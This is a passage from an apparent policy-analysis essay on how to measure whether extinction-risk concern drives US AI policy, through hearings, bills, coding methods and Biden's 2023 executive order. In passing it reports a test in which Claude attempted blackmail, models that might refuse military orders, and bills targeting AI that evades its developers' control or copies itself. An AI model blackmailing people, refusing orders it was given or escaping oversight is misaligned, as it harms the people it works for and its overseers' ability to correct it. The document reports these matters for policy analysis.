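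Some studies also record the speaker's purpose. The coding rules in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) class a paragraph from a hearing as grandstanding if the speaker praises or denounces someone, takes a position on a policy, or asks a question only to embarrass a witness. Asking for facts or expert opinion counts as seeking information. The distinction matters because a senator who asks an expert about loss of control may not be worried about it.

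Two people should then code the same passages separately, without discussing them. Suppose they look for extinction-risk concern in 100 passages, with these invented results:

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| First coder: no | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 11 | 89 | 100 |

They agree on 91 passages out of 100. That sounds excellent, but most passages have nothing to do with extinction, and two people who said "no" nearly every time would agree on most of them without reading anything. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

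κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first coder said "yes" to 10% of the passages and the second to 11%. By chance alone, they would both say "yes" 1.1% of the time (0.10 × 0.11) and both say "no" 80.1% of the time (0.90 × 0.89), so they would agree 81.2% of the time. They actually agreed 91% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.91 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many researchers want at least 0.7 or 0.8 before they trust the counts.

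The coders' similar totals hide their disagreement. One would report that 10% of passages were about extinction and the other 11%, but they chose the same passage only six times. They should review the nine passages they disagreed on, rewrite the rule and test it on a new batch, because reusing the old one would mostly test whether they remembered their discussion.

### Leach's reading of six Senate hearings

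Leach used thematic analysis, a method for finding recurring ideas, on 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach marked passages of one to six lines, most of them about three lines long, and grouped them into themes, but did not publish a count of how often each theme recurred. Because Leach worked alone, agreement between coders can't be calculated.

The first theme is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Stuart Russell, an academic at Berkeley, gave the largest estimate, putting the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. Altman told senators that OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not. Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat.

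The second theme is that AI is inevitable. Blumenthal compared its development to a gold rush and said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

Leach calls the third theme AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are building AI that serves the country and its values. Rijul Gupta, who runs Deep Media, contrasted China's state-driven approach with America's market-driven one and warned against copying Chinese rules. Coons wanted AI that "reinforces and strengthens open markets, open societies, and democracy". The theme overlaps with rivalry with China but is broader, since Leach also includes Montgomery's argument that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

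Leach concludes that discussion of AI's benefits crowded out present harms, but the transcript of the first hearing gives some reason to doubt that. Leach quotes Durbin on AI's potential, ending at "The list goes on and on." Durbin's next sentence was "And then, of course, the danger, and it's profound, as well." Blumenthal's opening statement listed housing discrimination, harassment of women, fraud and deepfakes as harms "we've seen" already. Leach could still be right about the six hearings as a whole, but working from short passages makes it easy to miss a qualification that follows, and a second coder or a simple count would have been a useful check.

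Extinction risk is not among the themes, although Altman, Russell, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio all testified. The subject did come up. Besides Altman's line about humanity, Leach quotes Blumenthal's belief that "superhuman AI" might be only "a couple of years away". Leach also mentions that Bengio and Russell had signed a 2023 open letter asking AI labs to pause work on more powerful systems for at least six months. Leach puts these details under the theme of inevitability, as evidence that Blumenthal knew experts wanted a pause and still thought it impossible.

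The research question explains at least part of the omission. Leach was looking for shared understandings that drew on older ideas of technological progress or on the industry's version of the public interest, and a warning of extinction from a professor who wants a pause fits neither. The topics of the hearings also contributed, because two of the six, with eight of the 21 witnesses, dealt with journalism and election deepfakes. Extinction may also have been a minor subject in the other four, which someone could check by recoding the transcripts with a category for it. Until then, the missing theme is weak evidence that senators ignored extinction or that industry kept it off the agenda.

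### Who counts as an industry witness

Leach writes that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants", but the study's appendix lists 21 witnesses, each with one or more affiliations. The industry share of those 21 depends on how one classifies people with mixed careers.

Eight witnesses are affiliated only with the technology industry: Altman, Montgomery, Amodei, William Dally of Nvidia, Brad Smith of Microsoft, and the heads of three smaller companies that work on synthetic voices or deepfake detection. They make up 38% of the witnesses. Counting anyone with a past or present industry tie adds five people and raises the share to 62%, close to Leach's ten in sixteen.

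The five are Marcus, Bengio, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, the former Google researcher Margaret Mitchell and William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI. It would be odd to count them as speaking for the industry, since Bengio had asked AI labs to stop training larger models and the last three testified at a hearing on insiders' perspectives. The narrower count of eight is better for a claim about company lobbying, but even that may be too high, because the three smaller firms could profit from anti-deepfake rules that a large developer would find costly. Without those firms' witnesses, five of the 21, or 24%, came from big technology companies or leading AI developers.

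The broad count supports a different claim, that most of the people who explained AI to these senators had learned about it partly inside the industry. Neither count measures how long witnesses spoke or how much attention senators paid them. Altman was one of 21 witnesses, but Blumenthal told him that the subcommittee had wanted him there because of his warnings.

### House sessions, and meetings without a transcript

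In June 2025 the House's select committee on China held a hearing whose title included the words "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Coding the hearing by title would put it under rivalry with China, which fits much of the discussion. But one witness, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for the AI Policy Network, told members that the country was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and another toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He said the second race "cannot be won – only survived". He asked for faster deployment and deregulation, and suggested that a treaty might be necessary.

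Jack Clark of Anthropic told the same committee that winning the race was necessary but that "We have to get safety right." Representative Neal Dunn asked him about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude had attempted blackmail. Representative Jill Tokuda raised superintelligence at the end of her time, too late for anyone to answer. Different passages of the hearing expressed rivalry with China and fear of losing control, sometimes from the same person. A coder who could assign only one category to each witness or each hearing would miss most of this.

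Positive titles are no more reliable as a guide to what a hearing discusses. Hearings in 2026 included "Less Hype, More Help" in March and, in December, the House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) on how AI "Is Improving American Lives". A title shows how the committee's leaders wanted to present the subject, but members can ask about something else.

News reports are also selective. On April 16, 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". The headline of *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article that Representative Dave Min's office posted, included the phrase "fears of 'destruction'". The word came from Representative Eli Crane, one of eight members whose remarks the article describes, who asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". The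 others brought up government data in chatbots, sexual deepfakes, models that might refuse military orders, the war with Iran, energy use, the risk of popular unrest and how to attract AI companies to a district. Representative Maxwell Frost feared that in ten years "the house is on fire", a remark too vague to assign to a particular risk.

Crane's question asked for expert opinion, so it would count as seeking information under the rules on grandstanding. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us", and then said the government should seriously fund AI safety research. People who fear extinction want that too, so Atkinson could support a bill to fund such research without being persuaded by fear of extinction.

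Legislators hear about AI in private meetings as well as public hearings. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of closed forums on AI for senators, including one on risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios". Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call the secrecy a consequential mistake, which they had objected to in a letter to Schumer in June 2023. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported plans for another private meeting on September 16, 2026. The planned speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Max Tegmark, a physicist, both of whom have warned that AI could wipe out humanity.

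Counts of public hearings leave out these events, so they may understate how often senators hear about extinction. They also leave out private meetings between senators and companies, such as those for which Blumenthal thanked OpenAI and IBM in May 2023. Outsiders can't tell which omission is larger.

### Letting a computer count

Keyword searches are much faster than reading, but they are error-prone. In the May 2023 hearing, a search for "China" would pick up Marcus's phrase "bulls in a China shop" and Blumenthal's reply that AI was more like "a bomb in a China shop". A search for "race" would find Senator Cory Booker talking about the race and gender a person might be born with. Beall used "existential" for the commercial contest with China as well as for superintelligence. A search for extinction terms would also miss Marcus's statement that employment was not Altman's worst fear, because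 it contains no such term.

Schiff (2024) used a more careful method than a simple keyword search. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* examined Twitter posts from 2017 to 2019 for three frames, or ways of presenting an issue: innovation, ethics and competition. "Competition" here means rivalry with China, not antitrust. Schiff kept a keyword only if at least 75% of its uses in a random sample matched the intended idea, a test that kept "moral" on the ethics list but removed "morale". Up to a quarter of a keyword's hits could still be wrong. Checking hits also can't reveal what a search missed, so Schiff coded some texts by hand. Machine learning is not clearly better. In another team's study of AI frames in the media, the best program was right about 76% of the texts it flagged and missed 13% of those it should have found.

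Members of Congress posted about AI on Twitter 1,477 times in those three years. Of these posts, 417 contained an innovation keyword, 413 an ethics keyword and 187 a competition keyword, and a post could count in more than one category. The share with an ethics keyword rose from almost zero to about half by the end of 2019, and the share with a competition keyword from almost zero to about a quarter. Only 291 of the 612 members who posted on Twitter mentioned AI, so the figures describe the roughly half who took an interest in it.

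Schiff then tested whether Congress follows the public. He compared the weekly number of posts from each, allowing for the tendency of one busy week to follow another. In weeks when the public posted about AI one standard deviation more than usual, members of Congress made about 1.5 more posts, against an average of 6.7. The increase was 20% for posts about innovation, 13% for ethics and under 4% for competition. Of these three results, only the one for innovation was statistically significant. A second method, which looked at effects in later weeks, gave similar results.

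Schiff infers that public discussion may influence Congress only when it concerns AI's economic side. The evidence for this is weak because there were only about two congressional posts on ethics a week, so few that a real effect of 13% could easily fail the significance test. He also cautions that some outside event might have prompted both the public and Congress to post.

None of the three frames is extinction risk. Schiff notes that an "AI safety" frame, which combines ethical concerns with existential risk, became more popular in the 2020s, after his data end. A 2018 post about human extinction might have been counted under ethics or not counted at all, depending on its wording. His study is good evidence that innovation, ethics and China all had Congress's attention before ChatGPT, but it doesn't show how extinction risk compared with them.

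A keyword can also lose its meaning. *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order Trump signed on September 29, 2026, directs federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that technology executives signed a separate accord the same day. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition.

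*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that, for now, the order applies "superintelligence" to everything the US Code already calls artificial intelligence, including any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for goals that people set. That definition would include a spam filter. Before the order, the word usually meant a system that surpasses human abilities, and often one to be afraid of, so a reader could misunderstand an agency document from October 2026 that may be using it for software that processes forms.

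The order covers only the executive branch and exempts statutory documents, so the old meaning of "superintelligence" survives elsewhere, which makes counting even harder. Representative Ted Lieu said Congress would not use "SI" except for a model at or near real superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders still calls for a ban on superintelligence in the older sense. Agencies are also inconsistent. Giella found a State Department page that calls an international agreement its main effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. The word's frequency in federal documents would probably rise sharply in autumn 2026 even if no one had become more worried.

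Researchers can avoid this problem by counting each branch of government separately and rechecking their keywords for documents written after September 2026. A person would still need to read some passages, such as Trump's statement in December that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "We have to be a little bit careful with that."

### From attention to cause

A careful count of hearings can show how much public attention a committee gave to each concern and how that changed, but not whether the attention affected policy. Blumenthal opened the May 2023 hearing by calling it the first of a series "intended to write the rules of AI". The subcommittee held all six hearings, but Congress has not enacted those rules. The hearing closest in subject to the Take It Down Act was about deepfakes in elections.

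Similarly, *Looking through a policy window* credits the people who promoted AI ethics with "remarkable success" in getting attention for the social side of AI, but calls that success partial because officials added ethics to a traditional strategy of economic and geopolitical goals.

Even when policy follows a hearing, both may have the same cause. Hawley said in May 2023 that "a year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing", because the technology had not yet reached public consciousness. ChatGPT's popularity could explain both the hearing and the order the White House issued five months later. In that case, the order might have been the same without any testimony. A chair can also call a hearing to build support for a bill staff have already drafted, and choose witnesses who will recommend it.

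To show that testimony changed a decision, a researcher would need evidence from outside the hearing, such as earlier drafts. Presidents and the Commerce Department can act without a hearing. Congress does use hearings to prepare legislation. Testimony from bereaved parents may have helped bills on chatbots more than Altman's testimony helped licensing, but only the history of those bills could show it.

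## Following AI bills from introduction to law

A member of Congress can ask about extinction at a hearing without committing to any policy. Introducing a bill commits the member a little more, because the bill has to say what the government should do, but one member can do it alone with little effort. In return, the member gets a press release and a text to bargain over later. Passing the bill is much harder, because a committee chair has to take it up, party leaders have to give it floor time, and its supporters in the Senate usually need 60 votes to end debate. Researchers can therefore use introduced bills to learn what members want to be seen doing, but they need enacted bills to learn what coalitions can pass.

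### How many AI bills get through

The fullest count is for the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025). *Governance at a Crossroads*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025), covers 150 AI bills from the Brennan Center's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker*, with texts and histories from Congress.gov. Committees approved 17 of the bills for consideration by the full House or Senate, and none of the 150 became law. Most bills reach the floor through a committee, so probably no more than about 17 passed even one chamber.

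| Congress | AI bills introduced | Reported from committee | AI bills enacted | Enacted share of all bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117th (2021–2023) | 75 | – | 6 (8%) | 7% |
| 118th (2023–2025) | 150 | 17 (11%) | 0 | 3% |

The two rows are not quite comparable because the figures for the 117th Congress come from an earlier count that included any bill with AI provisions, even if it was mainly about something else. By that rule, the 118th Congress passed at least one AI bill, the defense policy act of December 2024. Carvão and colleagues say the act set up AI courses and pilot programs in the Defense Department, created an AI Security Center and ordered officials to identify high-risk models. It did not regulate companies. Members often attach proposals to the annual defense act because Congress nearly always passes it, and a count of separate bills misses proposals that become law this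 way.

The 119th Congress, which ends in January 2027, has no equivalent count. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, put the number of AI bills in the dozens. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers only selected topics, listed one bill, the Take It Down Act, as enacted by August 3, 2026. That month The Center Square, a news service, reported that no general framework for AI had left committee in either chamber, although the White House had sent Congress a blueprint in March.

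### Sorting the bills by driver

Carvão and colleagues sorted their 150 bills by main topic, using software that picks out words common in one bill and rare in the others. They then checked the results with a GPT model. Their topics only roughly match the supposed drivers of policy.

| Main topic | Bills | Share | Closest driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible and ethical AI | 71 | 47% | Mostly consumer harm, perhaps with some extinction-risk concern |
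| National security | 24 | 16% | Rivalry with China or catastrophic misuse |
| Antitrust | 5 | 3% | Competition policy |
| Copyright | 4 | 3% | None |
| All other topics | 46 | 31% | Mixed |

The first category is large partly because of how the Brennan Center chose bills for its list. The center includes bills that would, for example, restrict high-risk AI or require companies to evaluate their systems, so the list will contain many bills about responsible AI regardless of what else members were introducing.

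Other trackers' categories are no easier to match to policy drivers. The American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* groups bills on children's chatbots, copyright, layoffs and the security of telephone networks under "Mitigating Harms". Nobody seems to have sorted a full set of bills by whether they respond to extinction risk. Someone would have to read the bills and apply a coding rule like the ones for hearings.

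Democrats were the main sponsors of 99 of the 150 bills. Republicans controlled the House in those years, so Democratic bills there needed the cooperation of Republican leaders. Only 54 of the 150 bills had sponsors from both parties.

### Weak concern, or a Congress that passes little

Members may not have cared much about AI, or these numbers may reflect how few bills Congress passes on anything. AI bills should have done worse than other bills if the first explanation is right, and about as well if the second is.

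In the 117th Congress, 8% of AI bills became law, compared with 7% of all bills. In the 118th, the overall rate fell to 3%. At that rate, 150 AI bills should have produced four or five laws. If each bill had an independent 3% chance, the probability of none becoming law would be 0.97¹⁵⁰, or about 1%. If the defense act counts as one success, the probability of at most one success is about 6%.

That looks like only slight evidence of weak concern. The same few leaders decided the fate of most of the bills, so the outcomes were not independent. The 3% also includes bills that hardly anyone opposes, such as those naming post offices, so it overstates the chances of a bill that would regulate a rich industry. A closer comparison is with the five antitrust bills aimed at large technology platforms in 2021. All five failed, even though several had support from both parties and that Congress passed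 a larger share of its bills.

State legislatures also passed AI bills at about the same rate as bills in general. According to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, states enacted 99 of 635 AI bills in 2024 (16%) and 145 of 1,208 in 2025 (12%), while the average for all state bills is a little under 15%. So AI bills do not seem to be unusually hard for legislatures in general to pass.

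Carvão and colleagues also asked congressional staff why the 118th Congress had passed no AI bill. Many first blamed its general lack of productivity. When pressed, they cited fear of falling behind China, polarization, too many competing bills and a preference for research funding and voluntary guidelines. Staff also described little urgency. One said Congress was most comfortable reacting to "a rupture or big problem", and AI had not yet caused one. A former Senate staffer gave a different reason: "It is in the interest of companies to do nothing". A policy adviser called industry's support or opposition "maybe the most important" factor.

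Congress's low productivity probably explains much of the drop from six laws to none, and lack of urgency may explain some of the rest. Neither explanation helps to rank the drivers. Bills about discrimination, deepfakes, China and catastrophic risk all failed in the 118th Congress, so the failure of the catastrophic-risk bills is not evidence that members cared less about that subject than about the others.

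### The proposals aimed at extreme risk

Since 2024, members of both parties have offered proposals specifically on the most dangerous things AI might do, but Congress has enacted none of them.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Dangers it covers | Furthest stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for Mitigating Extreme AI Risks (April 2024) | Senators Romney and Moran (R), Reed (D), King (I) | Help with biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons | Published framework |
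| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Senators Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Loss of control; weapons use by adversaries | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Representatives Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | Help with weapons; cyberattacks and crimes by AI acting alone; escape from control | Introduced, then revised |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Senator Sanders (I), Representative Casar (D) | Superintelligent AI and traits that might lead to it | Introduced |
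| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Senator Schiff (D) | Dangerous frontier models | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act (December 2026) | Representatives Beyer and Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Dangerous frontier models, including AI that improves itself | Discussion draft |

Existential risk featured more in Romney's remarks than in the 2024 framework. In Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say*, he complained that no regulation restricted actions that could have "existential, or health, or other serious consequences". The framework, as quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), is about catastrophic misuse of AI by foreign adversaries, terrorists and "less sophisticated bad actors". Its sponsors wanted a federal body to oversee only the largest models. Asked about the framework's chances that year, Romney said Congress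 moved "as slow as molasses".

A month after the framework came out, Chuck Schumer and three other senators published a roadmap for AI legislation, based on closed forums Schumer held in 2023. The senators called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research and left committees to draft the bills. Advocates complained that the roadmap played down the worst risks. Roll Call found that the roadmap and its accompanying material mentioned existential risk just once, in a note that some people at one forum were "quite concerned" about severe harm.

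The complaint is fair about emphasis, but it overlooks a passage, quoted by Wasil and Durgin, in which the senators ask committees to assess how likely artificial general intelligence is, how large its risks would be, and what policy should follow. (The term usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) A search for "existential" would miss that passage. Carvão and colleagues also found little in the roadmap about privacy and liability and a good deal about promoting innovation, so it did not pass over extinction in order to concentrate on present harms.

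Roll Call suggested that industry skeptics were one reason for the silence. An IBM executive had said at one of Schumer's forums that AI was not an existential risk and needed no licensing, and IBM and its subsidiaries had spent $5.6 million the year before lobbying on AI and other subjects. But OpenAI and Anthropic executives had signed a public statement in 2023 calling the risk of extinction a global priority, so senators were hearing from both sides of the industry, and IBM's view is only weak evidence for Roll Call's explanation.

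Hawley and Blumenthal went further than the 2024 framework. In 2023 they proposed that a federal agency license advanced models. Their 2025 bill would have the Energy Department test advanced systems for dangers, including loss of control, before companies could deploy them. In mid-September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

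Sanders and Casar's bill responds most plainly to concern about extinction risk. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, according to the magazine Reason, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

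### What the FRONTIER Act's history says about motives

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labor groups. Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the draft's provisions on frontier models as a separate bill on July 23, seven weeks after the draft appeared. A LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, called that fast for Congress on any subject.

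The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An AI model would have to contribute by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing such risks and hire outside auditors. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also face assessments by government-licensed organizations.

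People who fear extinction would welcome the clause about evading control, but the threshold of 50 casualties is so low that a member of Congress could support the whole bill without considering extinction. The bill also requires developers to reduce a model's risk only until its expected benefits outweigh that risk.

Obernolte apparently wanted to override state AI laws, while Trahan was apparently worried about cyberattacks. The legal research group LawAI recounts that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override those laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to join. In a press release from Obernolte's office, their cosponsor Scott Peters praised the bill for replacing fifty sets of state rules with uniform ones.

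Later events fit that account. By December Trahan had revised the bill so that it no longer overrode stronger state laws, and Obernolte's name was not on the new version, though the two were still talking. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports both facts without saying that one caused the other. If Obernolte's support depended on preemption, its removal would explain why his name was missing. None of this shows who wanted the clause on evading control, and finding out would require earlier drafts or an account from someone who worked on them.

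The motive for another House bill is better documented. George Whitesides's Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the Commerce Department's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), track how much AI research AI systems can do by themselves. His office presents the bill as a direct response to a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. The employees seem to have influenced at least the bill's subject, which closely matches their request, although a politician has reasons to credit a popular statement.

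### The Senate talks of September 2026

The best evidence that fear of extinction moved Congress comes from a bill that has not been introduced. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, was negotiating it with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the majority leader. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a Semafor report that their work was "motivated largely" by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving AI might end in human extinction.

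This is close to direct evidence of motive, but the people who described the motive were unnamed, and other pressures arrived at the same time. OpenAI emailed congressional offices on September 9 asking them to pass safety legislation. Hawley was also investigating a July cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face that one of OpenAI's tests had led to. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill the following week, only days after Coxon resigned. Drafting a bill on frontier AI normally takes much longer, so parts of it may have existed already. In that case, the resignation could explain the sudden hurry but not much of the bill's content.

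The draft, as far as reporters could learn, was a compromise among several aims. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) described a plan to make companies responsible for designing safe products, with a role for the federal courts. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws.

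A day after the report of momentum, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators were divided over how far to go. On September 16, a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, the coalition warned of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", asked for binding safety standards, and urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Because consumer groups and groups that fear extinction signed the same warning and the same defense of state laws, it is harder to credit either kind of group alone for whatever the coalition wins.

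The same day, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the November elections as essentially gone. By September 29 the negotiations had stopped, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz told Everett and Gold that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that the committee could take it up only after the election, in the final weeks of the old Congress.

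The chair of the relevant committee, the majority leader and a senior Democrat all wanted a bill but could not agree on what should be in it. Congress also now had the kind of rupture that staff had said it was waiting for, so weak concern is a poor explanation for this failure. Concern about extinction risk may well have helped start the talks, and it changed what senators worked on in September, but so far it has not changed any law.

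### Where the bills stood in December

In early December, members of Congress offered stronger bills than the Senate had been discussing. Hashim and colleagues, who write for a newsletter that favors strict AI safety rules, count three serious ones: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

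The bills differ in how far they go. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before the companies use them internally, and would make developers liable for some unintended harm their models do to outsiders. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Casar wants something close to this from the next Congress.

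The 2024 framework dealt with people misusing AI, while the SAFE AI Act also covers AI improving itself beyond human control. Over those two and a half years, concerns about extinction became much more visible in the texts members proposed. But the SAFE AI Act is only a draft with one Republican backer, and most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after enactment. The FRONTIER and MONITOR acts have no Republican sponsors.

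Bills that have not passed expire when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress controlled by Democrats. Before the election, Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu were preparing a House select committee on AI with subpoena power. LaCasse noted that the plan would likely face resistance from Democrats on the committees that already oversee AI, who might not want to share the work.

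## Biden's 2023 executive order and the safety-funded advisers

Congress passed none of the 150 AI bills in the Harvard count for 2023 and 2024, but President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 without needing its approval on October 30, 2023. People who think fear of extinction drives federal policy often cite this order, with some reason. It required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models, and researchers at a think tank that received money from a foundation worried about AI risk helped draft it.

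### What the order required

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), runs 36 pages and covers subjects as different as patents and prison management. Counts of its separate tasks vary. The Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* counts more than 100. *EO on AI*, a spreadsheet from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, lists 112. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), divides the tasks more finely and counts 150.

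The table below sorts Public Citizen's 112 tasks by stated purpose. Tasks on testing, reporting or releasing powerful general-purpose models count as frontier-model safety, whatever danger the testers are looking for. Tasks on labeling AI-generated pictures and text count as consumer protection, since labels mainly keep people from being fooled. A planned memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI counts as government use.

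| Purpose | Tasks | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's own use of AI, including hiring | 27 | 24% | Appoint a chief AI officer in each agency |
| Consumers, patients, students and privacy | 19 | 17% | Plan for the safe use of AI in health care |
| Catastrophic misuse, infrastructure and cyber defense | 17 | 15% | Get sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders |
| Research, skilled immigration and intellectual property | 15 | 13% | Speed up visas for AI experts |
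| Civil rights | 12 | 11% | Explain how housing law applies to tenant screening |
| Work abroad and coordination | 8 | 7% | Promote common technical standards |
| Frontier-model safety | 6 | 5% | Make developers report on powerful models |
| Workers | 5 | 4% | Study AI's effects on the labor market |
| Competition | 3 | 3% | Help small firms that make or use AI |

Someone else might classify a few of these tasks differently. For example, the Energy Department's task of building tools to test models for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers could go under misuse, which would leave five tasks under frontier models. Only one of the 112 tasks, the reporting duty, explicitly mentions anything like loss of control. The words "extinction", "existential" and "China" do not appear in the order.

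In Stanford HAI's longer, line-by-line tracker, frontier models account for the same share, 8 of 150 requirements, or 5%. Competition has a slightly larger share than in Public Citizen's list, with 8 requirements instead of 3 tasks, because Stanford separates several instructions about small businesses and chip subsidies that Public Citizen combines.

Counting tasks also gives a request to "consider" new guidance the same weight as a legal duty. Deadlines are a rough guide to what the White House wanted done first. In Stanford's analysis, 90% of the requirements in the order's safety section had a fixed deadline, compared with 64% of those on civil rights and half of those on workers and privacy. Stanford had found that under earlier AI orders, agencies more often carried out tasks with deadlines than those without. So safety mattered more to the drafters than its share of the tasks suggests,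 although most of that section is about misuse, infrastructure and cybersecurity. Stanford linked the section to growing concern about long-term national security risks, "particularly bioweapons risk".

### The duty to report large models

Nearly all of the order's 112 tasks were instructions to officials. Section 4.2 was one of the few parts that applied to private companies. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, what the order called a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health.

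A company had to report its training plans and how it protected the training from intruders. It had to say who held the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and how it protected them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things. Until the government wrote guidance on such tests, the company had to include any results it had on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using tools to influence events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". The order did not require companies to run these tests, so a company that had never checked whether its model could copy itself had no results to report.

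Officials can't easily predict what an unfinished model will be able to do, so the order used computing power as a temporary test, which Commerce could later replace. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical top speed of 10²⁰ operations per second if the machines were in one data center and connected by a fast enough network.

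The two main thresholds fit together. A cluster running at exactly the reportable speed would need this long to train a reportable model:

10²⁶ operations / 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days

Real training runs use only part of a cluster's theoretical speed. If we assume 40%, the run takes 29 days. Under the rule, officials would have learned about clusters that could produce a reportable model in roughly a month, even if their owners had not started training one.

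Because an executive order can bind companies only where a statute allows it, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act. Congress passed this law in 1950, during the Korean War, to let presidents direct industry for national defense, and it also lets the government demand information from companies about what they can produce. According to Stanford's tracker, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the AI reports in January 2024 as a survey requiring companies to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model".

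The duty's stated purpose is therefore poor evidence of motive, since lawyers using this law would have cited defense whatever the drafters feared.

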